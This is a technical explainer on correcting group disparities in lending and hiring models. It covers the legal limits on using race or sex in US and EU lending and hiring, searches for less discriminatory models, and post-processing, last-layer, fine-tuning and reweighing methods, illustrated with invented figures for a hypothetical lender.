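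The need to retrain is less obvious when several organizations share a score. Blattner and Nelson note that credit scores affect rental housing, insurance and hiring as well as loans. Each organization has its own cut-off and cares about a different outcome, so thresholds that equalize one lender's true positive rates don't help tenants. A landlord would need its own thresholds, and may have neither group labels nor enough outcome data to set them. Recalibrating the shared score can help everyone who uses it to predict the same outcome, but only a more informative score can improve the ranking for all of them.

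### When retraining or new data is unavoidable

The tests also show whether retraining on the existing data would be enough.

| Finding | What can fix it | Is the existing data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Only calibration differs | Group recalibration | Yes, without retraining |
| ROC curves match, but error rates differ | Group thresholds | Yes, without retraining |
| One curve is lower, and a more flexible model raises it | Retraining with that model | Yes |
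| One curve is lower, and the group's error is still falling as data grow | More cases from that group, then retraining | No |
| One curve is lower, and neither a better model nor more cases would help | New features, then retraining | No |
| The label measures the wrong thing | A better label, then retraining | Only if the records contain one |
| No single decision to adjust | Changing the model, or correcting each use separately | Depends on the cause |

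If a model has several of these problems at once, the team should fix the label first, because a new label changes who counts as a true positive and makes every ROC curve and learning curve drawn with the old label out of date. Changing the label doesn't always require collecting new data. In Obermeyer and colleagues' case, the health records already existed.

Retraining on the same labels and features repeats any mistake in the labels and doesn't reduce the noise from uninformative features, even with a fairness constraint. The new model may have a smaller measured gap, but if that comes from serving group A worse, the lender could have achieved the same result by adjusting thresholds in an afternoon.

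Collecting new features or outcomes can take months. In the meantime, a team can use thresholds if some setting keeps every group's error rates within the team's limits. If no setting does, the team should either not use the model for those decisions or have people review cases from the group whose cases it ranks inaccurately.

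## Legal limits on using group membership in decisions

Group thresholds take the least time and compute of any fix for a finished model, but they can also be the riskiest legally. Under the second lender's rule for exact equal opportunity, every group B applicant in the middle score band gets a loan, but only two thirds of group A applicants in that band do. Two applicants with the same score can therefore get different answers because of their group. If the groups are races or sexes, a refused applicant from A could use the lender's own software as evidence of discrimination.

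US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without a good enough business reason. A single cut-off can lead to a claim of disparate impact, but replacing it with a different cut-off for each group to narrow the gap can lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

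### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering a protected characteristic in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. It also bars them from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law permits or requires it. A cut-off that depends on an applicant's race or sex breaks both rules, as do group recalibration and reject-option classification, which also need the applicant's group to reach a decision.

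Age is an exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. Any system, statistically sound or not, may favour these applicants, so a lender could set a lower cut-off for them.

Lenders used to have another option, the special purpose credit program, which offers loans to a disadvantaged group on special terms. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes a rule of April 22, 2026 that stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The rule also removed the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact, and stated that the Act does not recognize such liability.

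That change is in force but faces two lawsuits. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21. Written arguments in that case run until January 12, 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit in October. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the first case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the majority may well side with the CFPB. But Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model* that courts have so far consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact.

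Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, also covers disparate impact, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, and states have their own rules. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) describes the industry's complaint that the state is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Federal enforcement has declined, however. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

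For now, federal regulators are much less likely to act against a lender for leaving a gap between groups, but using race or sex to close that gap is as risky as before. This strengthens the case for methods that don't need group labels at decision time.

### Hiring in the United States

Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has explicitly barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs for them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether a machine-generated CV score counts as such a test, but an employer that sets different thresholds for different groups would also face the general ban on disparate treatment.

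The text of Title VII also covers disparate impact, so an agency cannot remove that protection by changing a regulation. An employer whose selection method disadvantages a group must show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions apply to AI hiring tools.

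But in September 2025 the agency announced that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to a letter to its chair from Congressman Scott. Workers can still sue on that basis. The agency also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers can justify a test that disadvantages a group. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

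The Justice Department wants a much weaker standard. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, a department opinion presumes that selection procedures are job-related and allows liability only for those with "no plausible job-relatedness". Former leaders of the federal employment agencies say this contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent. Their objection looks strong, because Title VII requires the employer to prove job-relatedness.

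### Group labels in training and testing

Using group labels to test a model is legally much safer than using them in a decision. Regulation B lets lenders use otherwise restricted information for a *self-test*, a check on whether they comply with the law. But the labels are often hard to get. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't collect applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Errors in these estimates carry over into the measured gap between groups.

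Lawyers disagree most about using group membership in training. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on fair lending. Many lenders keep group labels from the people who build models, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer described teams that were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. A bank lawyer said people in the industry don't think they can use demographics directly to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues reject this view but leave the legal argument to other work.

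The argument for using group labels in training is that the finished model can apply the same formula to everyone without knowing anyone's group. But the labels still shaped the formula, and Regulation B bans considering race or sex in "any aspect" of a credit transaction. Its current commentary also treats neutral criteria as discrimination if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed them to advantage or disadvantage a group. A critic could try to apply this rule to a model trained to approve more applicants from group B.

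As a compromise, some firms train many models without group labels and use the labels only to choose between them. The legal department of one lender in the study approved this. Another lender gave its developers a tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anyone's race, but capped the number of runs because repeated testing can turn into training. With 150 runs, a developer could keep whatever changes improved the result and so build group information into the model indirectly.

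The timing of a change to a model also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial pattern, without strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the majority said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. By analogy, a change to a model is easier to defend if the team makes it before the model has scored real applicants. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing adverts also relied on group statistics, though it is not a precedent for lending.

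### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A *less discriminatory alternative* is a different model or policy that meets the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. A firm can lose a disparate-impact case if it refuses to use such an alternative. This gives firms a reason to search for one before anyone sues, and regulators used to expect lenders to document their searches. The CFPB's new rule removes much of that pressure for loans other than mortgages, at least while the rule remains in effect.

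The search usually involves training several models without group labels, testing each on held-out cases with a single cut-off for everyone, and choosing the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. The second lender's results might look like this, with invented figures for the new models.

| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 75.3% | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.10 |
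| Current model without one feature | 75.1% | 0.89 and 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Gradient boosting, first settings | 76.2% | 0.92 and 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gradient boosting, second settings | 75.9% | 0.91 and 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Gradient boosting, third settings | 73.0% | 0.86 and 0.85 | 0.01 |

If the lender insists on the highest accuracy, it has to use the first boosted model, which widens the gap. If it accepts up to one percentage point less accuracy, it can use the second, which halves the gap and approves more creditworthy people in both groups. The third nearly closes the gap, but partly by refusing more people in group A who would repay.

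Lenders differ widely on how much performance they will give up to reduce a disparity. In Black and colleagues' study, some firms searched thousands of models and accepted a loss of 1% to 2%, while others accepted none. One vendor recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another asked why firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% to 5% before retraining it but wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

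The law doesn't set a single standard for how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds that courts and regulators have asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to serve the same purpose. The federal housing department rejected the strictest version in its 2013 rule and again in 2023. A team should therefore decide how much loss of effectiveness it will tolerate, and record why, before it sees the results.

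Computing time depends mainly on the number of models trained. If one training run takes ten minutes, removing each of 40 features in turn takes under seven hours on one machine, and training 1,000 candidates takes about a week. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said their firms relied mainly on removing one feature at a time, known as *drop-one* analysis, but several said it no longer works for complex models. These models can often reconstruct a missing feature from the others. Samad and colleagues suggest that lenders with few resources start by comparing types of model, such as logistic regression and gradient boosting, because this takes far fewer runs than tuning every setting of one type.

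A low-compute search for a fairer model may find nothing useful. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe, using the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011, but it uses group labels in training.

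The ratio can also miss the problem a team set out to fix. In US hiring, the Uniform Guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The second lender approves 70% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.86, yet it turns away creditworthy people in B twice as often as in A.

A firm cannot prove that no better model exists. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm is insufficient, so the law also needs a standard of reasonableness. They identify mathematical and computational limits on the search, but find these limits formally weak and therefore a poor excuse for not searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a stopping rule under which a firm keeps training models as long as the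 expected reduction in disparity is worth the cost of continuing. The paper also gives a procedure for showing that a search was sufficient.

Comparing more models also makes it more likely that the winner was lucky on the test set. The second lender's release test had a margin of error of about ±0.08, larger than the difference in gap between its current model and the second boosted one. The lender should therefore put the winner through the same release checks as new thresholds.

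### European Union law

EU directives distinguish *direct discrimination*, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from *indirect discrimination*, applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is not discriminatory if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives cover racial or ethnic origin and sex in lending, and also religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work.

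The necessity test gives European firms a reason to compare models, because a lender will struggle to show that its model is necessary if another would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. However, setting different thresholds by ethnicity or sex risks direct discrimination. The directives allow some positive action to help disadvantaged groups, but in its 1995 *Kalanke* judgment the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. A lower cut-off that applies automatically to a whole group is open to the same objection.

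The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit assessment and employment. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit, employment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law, they start on August 2, 2028.

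Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Retraining with a new type of model is more likely to count as a significant change than moving a cut-off, so a team planning a major retraining should consider the date.

The 2026 regulation also added Article 4a, which already applies. It lets firms process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not in this legal category. The permission now extends beyond providers of high-risk systems to the organizations that use them, and to other AI systems where bias could cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination. A firm must meet several conditions:

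- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The firm limits re-use, protects the data with measures such as pseudonymization, and controls and records access.
- No other party receives or can access the data, which could rule out sending records to an outside auditor.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
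- The firm's records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit a one-off test or retraining better than group thresholds, which would need the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system ran. Article 4a also permits a firm only to process the data, not to treat applicants differently.

### How the methods compare

In this table, testing includes setting cut-offs and choosing between finished models.

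| Method | Labels in training | Labels in testing | Labels in the decision | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds, group recalibration, reject-option classification | No | Yes | Yes | Does any exception allow different treatment by group? |
| Pre-processing that edits each applicant's features by group | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same |
| Reweighting the data, or a fairness constraint in training | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Does a label that shaped the model count as considering group membership? |
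| Search for a less discriminatory model | No | Yes | No | Is choosing a model for its smaller gap lawful, and how much accuracy must the firm give up? |
| Measuring gaps only | No | Yes | No | May the firm collect or estimate the labels, and how must it protect them? |

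## Training a small correction instead of the whole model

Group thresholds require knowing each applicant's group at decision time, but many lenders cannot record or use this information. Retraining the whole model avoids this problem but may take more time or computing power than the team has. The four methods below fall between these two options and are listed in order of the access they need.

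| Method | Access to the base model | What the team trains |
|---|---|---|
| Additive correction | Its scores, plus applicants' features | A small model that adjusts the score |
| Cut-offs from estimated groups | Its scores, plus applicants' features | A model that estimates group membership |
| Last-layer retraining | Its last layer and the values that feed into it | A new last layer |
| Fine-tuning | All its weights | Some or all of the weights, starting from their current values |

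The first two methods are post-processing because they leave the base model unchanged, while the other two retrain part of it or adjust it. All four usually require group labels for a sample of past cases, but none requires an applicant's recorded group at decision time unless the base model already uses it.

### Adding a correction to the score

Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, keep the base model's score and add a correction T that depends on the applicant's features x:

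f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x)

For a yes-or-no outcome, these scores are log-odds, which a model converts into probabilities. T can be as simple as a linear formula. It takes only the features as input, so the lender needs group labels only to train it.

The team chooses the T that minimizes

average of d(f_base(x) + T(x), f_base(x)) + λ × U(f_base + T)

Here d measures how far the correction moves each prediction, U measures unfairness between groups, and λ sets the weight given to unfairness. The team can take U from any in-processing method that adds an unfairness penalty to training. For equal opportunity, U could compare the scores of applicants who repaid in the two groups. The lender can calculate the first term without outcomes or group labels, so it can use all past applications, including those it refused.

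Suppose the second lender's application form asks about rent, but its base model makes little use of the answer. In the low score band, 80 people have a long record of paying rent on time. Twenty are in group A, of whom 6 repaid, and 60 are in group B, of whom 25 repaid. A correction that adds 1.4 to their log-odds raises their scores from 22% to 53%, and the lender approves them. (These numbers are invented.)

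With the correction, the true positive rates are 0.91 in A and 0.90 in B, and accuracy is 74.1%. Using group thresholds to reach 0.90 in B added 75 bad loans there and lowered accuracy to 72.0%. The correction adds 35 bad loans in B and 14 in A. It also creates a gap of about 10 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates. Only 39% of the 80 people repaid, so their new score of 53% is too high. The lender should not use the corrected score to set interest rates.

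### Why a correction can match in-processing

In-processing would use the same penalty U to retrain the whole model. Țifrea and colleagues proved that training only the correction T can give an identical result for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

Linear regression shows why. If the base model minimizes squared error, its remaining errors are uncorrelated with every feature. For any other linear model f on the same training data, this means that

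average (f(x) − y)² = average (f(x) − f_base(x))² + average (f_base(x) − y)²

The last term does not depend on f, so minimizing prediction error plus a penalty gives the same f as minimizing the distance from the base model plus that penalty, for any λ.

The proof does not cover neural networks, but linear corrections to small networks nearly matched in-processing on four datasets about income, reoffending and school exams. The proof also suggests that staying close to the base model is a good substitute for predicting outcomes only if the base model has already learned what it can. If it missed a useful pattern, the first term penalizes the changes needed to learn it.

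FRAPPÉ saves time mostly when many settings are tried. Țifrea and colleagues traced the fairness–accuracy frontier on the Adult census data with eight values of λ and ten random seeds, for a total of 80 runs. Two in-processing methods took 85.4 and 113.4 minutes, while their FRAPPÉ versions took 11.7 and 14.8 minutes, including training the base model. A single in-processing run on a dataset this small takes about a minute, so a lender with one setting to try would save little time. The advantage should grow with the size of the base model, because FRAPPÉ trains that model only once.

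FRAPPÉ also works with models that many in-processing methods cannot train, such as random forests. With such models, it reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates by as much as 32% to 53%, depending on the dataset, compared with FairProjection, a strong earlier post-processing method. Prediction error rose by no more than 2%.

### When few group labels are available

Țifrea and colleagues also kept the group labels for only 0.1% of the Adult training data, which is fewer than 50 people. The in-processing method then did no better than a crude rule that follows the base model for a random share of people and gives everyone else the favourable outcome. It had memorized the few labelled cases, so the gap in false positive rates disappeared on the training data but kept growing on the test data.

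FRAPPÉ reached a similarly small gap on the test data with much lower prediction error. Its base model learns from everyone's outcomes before the fairness step begins, so the team can limit overfitting in the correction without weakening the predictions. The experiment was a proof of concept on one dataset. A lender with 50 labelled cases could train such a correction, but that is far too few cases to check that it worked.

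### Setting cut-offs from estimated group membership

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* replaces the recorded group with an estimate. The team trains a second model to predict group membership from the features, then solves a linear program to find the best cut-off t for each group. For demographic parity, the lender approves an applicant if

score ≥ P(A | x) × t_A + P(B | x) × t_B

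If the cut-offs are 55% for A and 45% for B, an applicant with an 80% chance of belonging to B needs a score of 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 45% = 47%. Equal opportunity concerns only applicants who will repay, so for that measure the second model has to estimate the chance that an applicant both belongs to a group and will repay.

If the group estimates are poor, the true gap can exceed the limit the team set. The paper proves that when the permitted gap is α, the true gap is at most α + ε, where ε measures the error in the estimates relative to each group's size. If the estimates are off by one percentage point on average, ε can be as high as 0.04 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.20 for one that makes up a tenth.

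Poor estimates can also reduce accuracy, especially when the permitted gap α is small. The bound on the extra errors is proportional to ε/(α + ε). With ε = 0.05, this fraction is 0.2 at a permitted gap of 0.20 and 0.5 at a gap of 0.05.

The gap stays within its limit if the group estimates are multicalibrated, which here means correct on average among people with the same score and the same group estimates. They can still be wrong about individual people's groups. In the paper's experiments, calibrating the estimates often made decisions fairer or more accurate, though not on every dataset. Using each person's recorded group instead usually reduced the gaps further.

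The direction of the group predictor's mistakes also matters. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) studied the case where no dataset records both group and outcome. They simulated a group predictor that was wrong 4% of the time and calculated the largest gap in error rates that could exist between the true groups. Equalizing error rates between the predicted groups lowered this worst case when the mistakes were evenly split, but when every mistake went in one direction, the same correction raised the worst case for false positive rates above that of the uncorrected model.

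Bharti and colleagues' own method allows for uneven mistakes in predicting group membership. On chest X-rays, with a sex predictor that was wrong 2.3% of the time, it lowered the guaranteed upper limit on the gap in true positive rates from about 0.10 to 0.06. The simpler correction left a smaller actual gap in that test, but a team without group labels could not have known this. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) derives similar worst-case limits for calibration.

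These methods do not remove the legal problem. A lender barred from using an applicant's race should not assume that it may use an estimate of race instead. FRAPPÉ raises a related question, because its correction was strongly correlated with the protected attribute on both Adult and COMPAS.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network turns its inputs into internal features, layer by layer, and its last layer combines those features into a score. If the network has learned the right features but weights them wrongly, training a new last layer can be enough.

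In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) freeze every layer except the last. They run a balanced set of held-out cases through the frozen layers and fit a logistic regression to the resulting features. This takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image networks.

In a balanced set, each combination of group and outcome has the same number of cases. If the second lender used half its held-out data, it would have 125 cases for each of its four combinations, or 500 in total. That might be enough for a network with 32 features in its final hidden layer. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048, and a new last layer on it would easily overfit 500 cases. Half the people in the balanced set repaid, compared with 57% of the lender's borrowers, so the lender would also have to recalibrate the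 new scores.

The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land, so a network can learn to guess the bird's type from the background. Each combination of bird type and background is a group, and Kirichenko and colleagues' network classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognize the birds but was giving the background too much weight.

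Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 in this way. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.2% on Waterbirds, and from 41.6% to 85.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity photos. Earlier published results for the method are higher, at 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Octadion and colleagues deliberately used a simple training set-up for the frozen layers, which may explain part of the difference.

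High accuracy in the worst group does not guarantee equal error rates. The second lender's base model correctly classifies 90% of repayers in A, 80% of repayers in B and 60% of defaulters in each group. A method that improved accuracy only for the defaulters in both groups would raise the worst group's accuracy but leave the 10-point gap between repayers in A and B. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) is closer to the lender's problem. It tested three fairness measures on CelebA and concluded that retraining the last layer on reweighted data was enough to promote fairness.

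### Whether the frozen layers know enough

Last-layer retraining can work only if the frozen layers already carry the information needed to make predictions for the group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that they often do. The researchers varied the balance of groups in two image and two text datasets. Fitting a new last layer to data with a given balance gave much the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network on data with that balance. The match was closest on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, some of them toxic.

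The gain came from using balanced data, because a new last layer gave no real improvement when the held-out cases were as unbalanced as the original training data. But on one of the text datasets, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

Octadion and colleagues tested the condition on frozen features from four networks, including one never trained with labels. With an ordinary last layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across the networks and datasets. Methods designed to help the worst group averaged between 63% and 95%. The researchers excluded 33 of the 200 runs for falling below minimum accuracies set in advance, so these figures somewhat overstate performance.

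The same study found a task where thresholds did as well as a new last layer. The task was to return a set of possible labels, meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. With features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, an ordinary model with separate thresholds for each group included the right label for 85.4% of the worst group on Waterbirds. A model with a retrained last layer and one shared threshold included it for 85.0%.

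### Fine-tuning a finished network

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, adjust a finished network's existing weights using held-out data. Their objective is balanced accuracy, but any version of the network with a gap of 0.05 or more scores zero. They tried three ways of searching for better weights:

- **Random perturbation** multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 and picks the best cut-off. It repeats this many times and keeps the best version.
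- **Layer-wise optimization** searches for better weights in one layer at a time.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning** trains a second network to estimate the gap from a small batch of cases. The real gap jumps whenever a decision changes, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly, but it can reduce this smoother estimate.

Savani and colleagues tuned each method to take about 30 minutes on tabular data. Fine-tuning generally beat three post-processing methods, including reject-option classification, on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset. They acknowledge that the comparison favoured fine-tuning, because they judged the results by the same objective that it optimized. They also found it hard to keep the fairness gap below 0.05 on new cases, because the datasets were small.

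The image results in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* are difficult to rely on because the conference paper and the full-length version report the same three scores for different tasks. The scores, for adversarial fine-tuning, range from 0.905 to 0.917. In the conference paper, the task is recognizing smiles, and the original network scored about 0.53. In the full-length version, the task is recognizing young people, and the original score is about 0.82.

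The full-length version also shows how much fairness depends on the starting network. Across ten random seeds, the gap in true positive rates between racial groups on COMPAS averaged 0.194, with a standard deviation of 0.027, while the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.006. A team with a small network could therefore train several copies with different seeds before trying anything more elaborate, then put the one with the smallest gap through the usual release checks.

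Fine-tuning can change the lower layers, so in principle it can repair more than a new last layer can. But a few thousand held-out cases are unlikely to teach a large network features it didn't learn from its original training data. Adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen language model, have a similar limit. Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which have no layers to retrain, so an additive correction suits these models better.

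### Information that a correction cannot supply

Kirichenko and colleagues built a case where the frozen layers lack the information a new last layer needs. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below, such as a car or a truck. Only the lower picture determines the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit matched every time, the new layer could still distinguish handwritten digits or items of clothing in the lower picture, but not cars from trucks. The network had been able to classify every training image without learning that difference.

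Sometimes the earlier layers contain information that is lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new classifier to selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A team can try this before retraining the network.

An additive correction is limited instead to the information on the application form, including answers that the base model ignored. The second lender's correction worked because the form asked about rent. Without that question, neither a correction nor a fine-tuned network could have used rent records to find the 25 extra repayers in B's low band. The thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied have the same problem on a much larger scale.

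The team can decide whether to retrain fully by repeating the test with a more flexible model trained from scratch on the same inputs. If that model's ROC curve for group B is clearly higher than the corrected score's, full retraining can recover information that the correction missed.

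## Retraining with changed data or a fairness constraint

A team that has to retrain can change the training data or the training objective. Cruz and Hardt found that setting thresholds on an accurate model matched or beat every such method they tested, so these methods are most useful when a lender cannot use applicants' groups at decision time.

The examples use the second lender's training set, which has 8,100 people from group A and 900 from group B. Suppose they repaid at the same rates as the people in the lender's held-out data, 60% in A and 50% in B.

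### Reweighing

*Reweighing*, a method by Kamiran and Calders, gives each training case a weight so that group and outcome are no longer related in the weighted data. It needs group labels, outcomes and a learning algorithm that accepts weights, as most do. The weight for a person in group g with outcome y is

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is the share of cases this combination would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up. For example, B makes up 10% of the lender's cases and 59% of all borrowers repaid, so B's repayers would be 5.9% of the data. They are actually 5%, so each gets a weight of 5.9/5 = 1.18.

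| | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 4,860 | 3,240 | 450 | 450 |
| Weight | 0.983 | 1.025 | 1.180 | 0.820 |
| Weighted cases | 4,779 | 3,321 | 531 | 369 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 59% in both groups. The lender trains its model as usual, except that each mistake counts in proportion to the weight of the training example.

These weights are designed for demographic parity, because they remove the difference in base rates. They do not necessarily narrow the gap in true positive rates. If a flexible model can infer people's groups from their features, reweighing has much the same effect as using a different cut-off for each group. Reweighing multiplies B's odds of repayment by 1.18/0.82, or 1.44, which raises the score of B's middle band from 57% to 66% and of its low band from 25% to 32%. With a cut-off of 50%, this is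 like using cut-offs of 41% for B and 51% for A on the old scores. No band's score crosses the cut-off, so the lender would make the same decisions as before.

Reweighing has a weaker effect if the model cannot infer group membership well. It also leaves B with only 10% of the total weight, so it does not help a model that has too few cases from B to learn from. Because it takes only one ordinary training run, it is a sensible first attempt when the labels are sound and the main concern is approval rates.

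### Resampling and synthetic records

*Resampling* changes how often each case appears in the training data. To match the weights above, the lender would copy 81 of B's repayers and delete 81 of its defaulters, and do the reverse in A. Resampling suits learning algorithms that don't accept weights.

A team can also use resampling to give the groups equal influence. The lender could include each person from B nine times, but a flexible model might then memorize those 900 people. Or it could keep only 900 people from A, which would throw away 7,200 useful cases.

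The evidence for resampling is mixed. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight common engineering practices on five datasets and found that oversampling, which adds copies of rare cases, and filling in missing values both balanced fairness and performance well. But the benefits varied by dataset, and fairness improved significantly on German credit data but not on the Adult census data. The study also trained only one type of model, once for each combination of practice and dataset.

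*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reported less encouraging results from a larger test, which compared 13 methods with well-tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. Resampling improved results for both groups on two datasets, but on two others it helped the better-served group and harmed the worse-served one. Random rotations, shifts and similar changes to the training images, which need no group labels, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets, although the performance gap between the groups grew on five.

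*Synthetic records* are invented cases that resemble real ones. The Fair-SMOTE method picks a real case, finds similar cases with the same group and outcome, and creates a new case between them, repeating this until every combination of group and outcome is equally large. The lender would need 10,440 synthetic records, more than its 9,000 real ones, and 4,410 of them would be repayers in B modelled on just 450 people. These records can fill gaps in a sparse dataset, but they contain no new evidence about who repays.

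These methods can also increase bias on attributes they don't target. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, used several methods to correct bias on one attribute, such as sex, and then measured bias on another, such as race. Fair-SMOTE and a newer method, FairGenerate, reduced the gap in true positive rates on the first attribute by 29% and 43% on average, but roughly doubled the gap in favourable decisions on the second. None of the other methods changed any gap on the second attribute by more than 5%.

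Xiao and colleagues propose correlation tuning, a method that takes less compute and works by changing the recorded group of some people in the training data. The second lender would relabel 198 of A's repayers as members of B, which would bring the repayment rate to 59% in both groups. An optimized version of the method improved fairness in 97.8% of their tests. Because the method changes only the group column, it has no effect on a model that doesn't use group membership as an input, which rules it out for many lenders.

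### Collecting new cases, features or labels

New cases are worth the cost when a group's error is still falling as its data grow. On the lender's learning curve, the first 2,700 extra cases from group B give three quarters of the reduction in error that would come from raising B's total to 8,100, the same as A's. The lender should probably stop after adding those 2,700 cases.

The delay may matter more than the price, because a lender that defines default over twelve months has to wait a year for each new outcome. To learn about the people it now refuses in B's low band, it would have to lend to some of them, and about 75 of every 100 would default.

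New features can be much quicker to get, because the lender already knows how its old loans ended. It could ask past borrowers if it can look up their rent payments, then retrain on the same outcomes. The main risk is that borrowers who agree differ from those who don't. Switching to a better label is quickest of all if the records already contain one, as they did in Obermeyer and colleagues' health study.

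New data can introduce their own bias. If all the new cases from B come from one branch or one unusual year, the model may learn the peculiarities of that branch or year. The team should collect some cases from A in the same way and keep part of the new data for testing.

### Adding a penalty for the gap

The simplest change to training is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

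average prediction loss + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Gradient-based training usually uses a gap in scores, which changes smoothly, instead of the gap in decisions.

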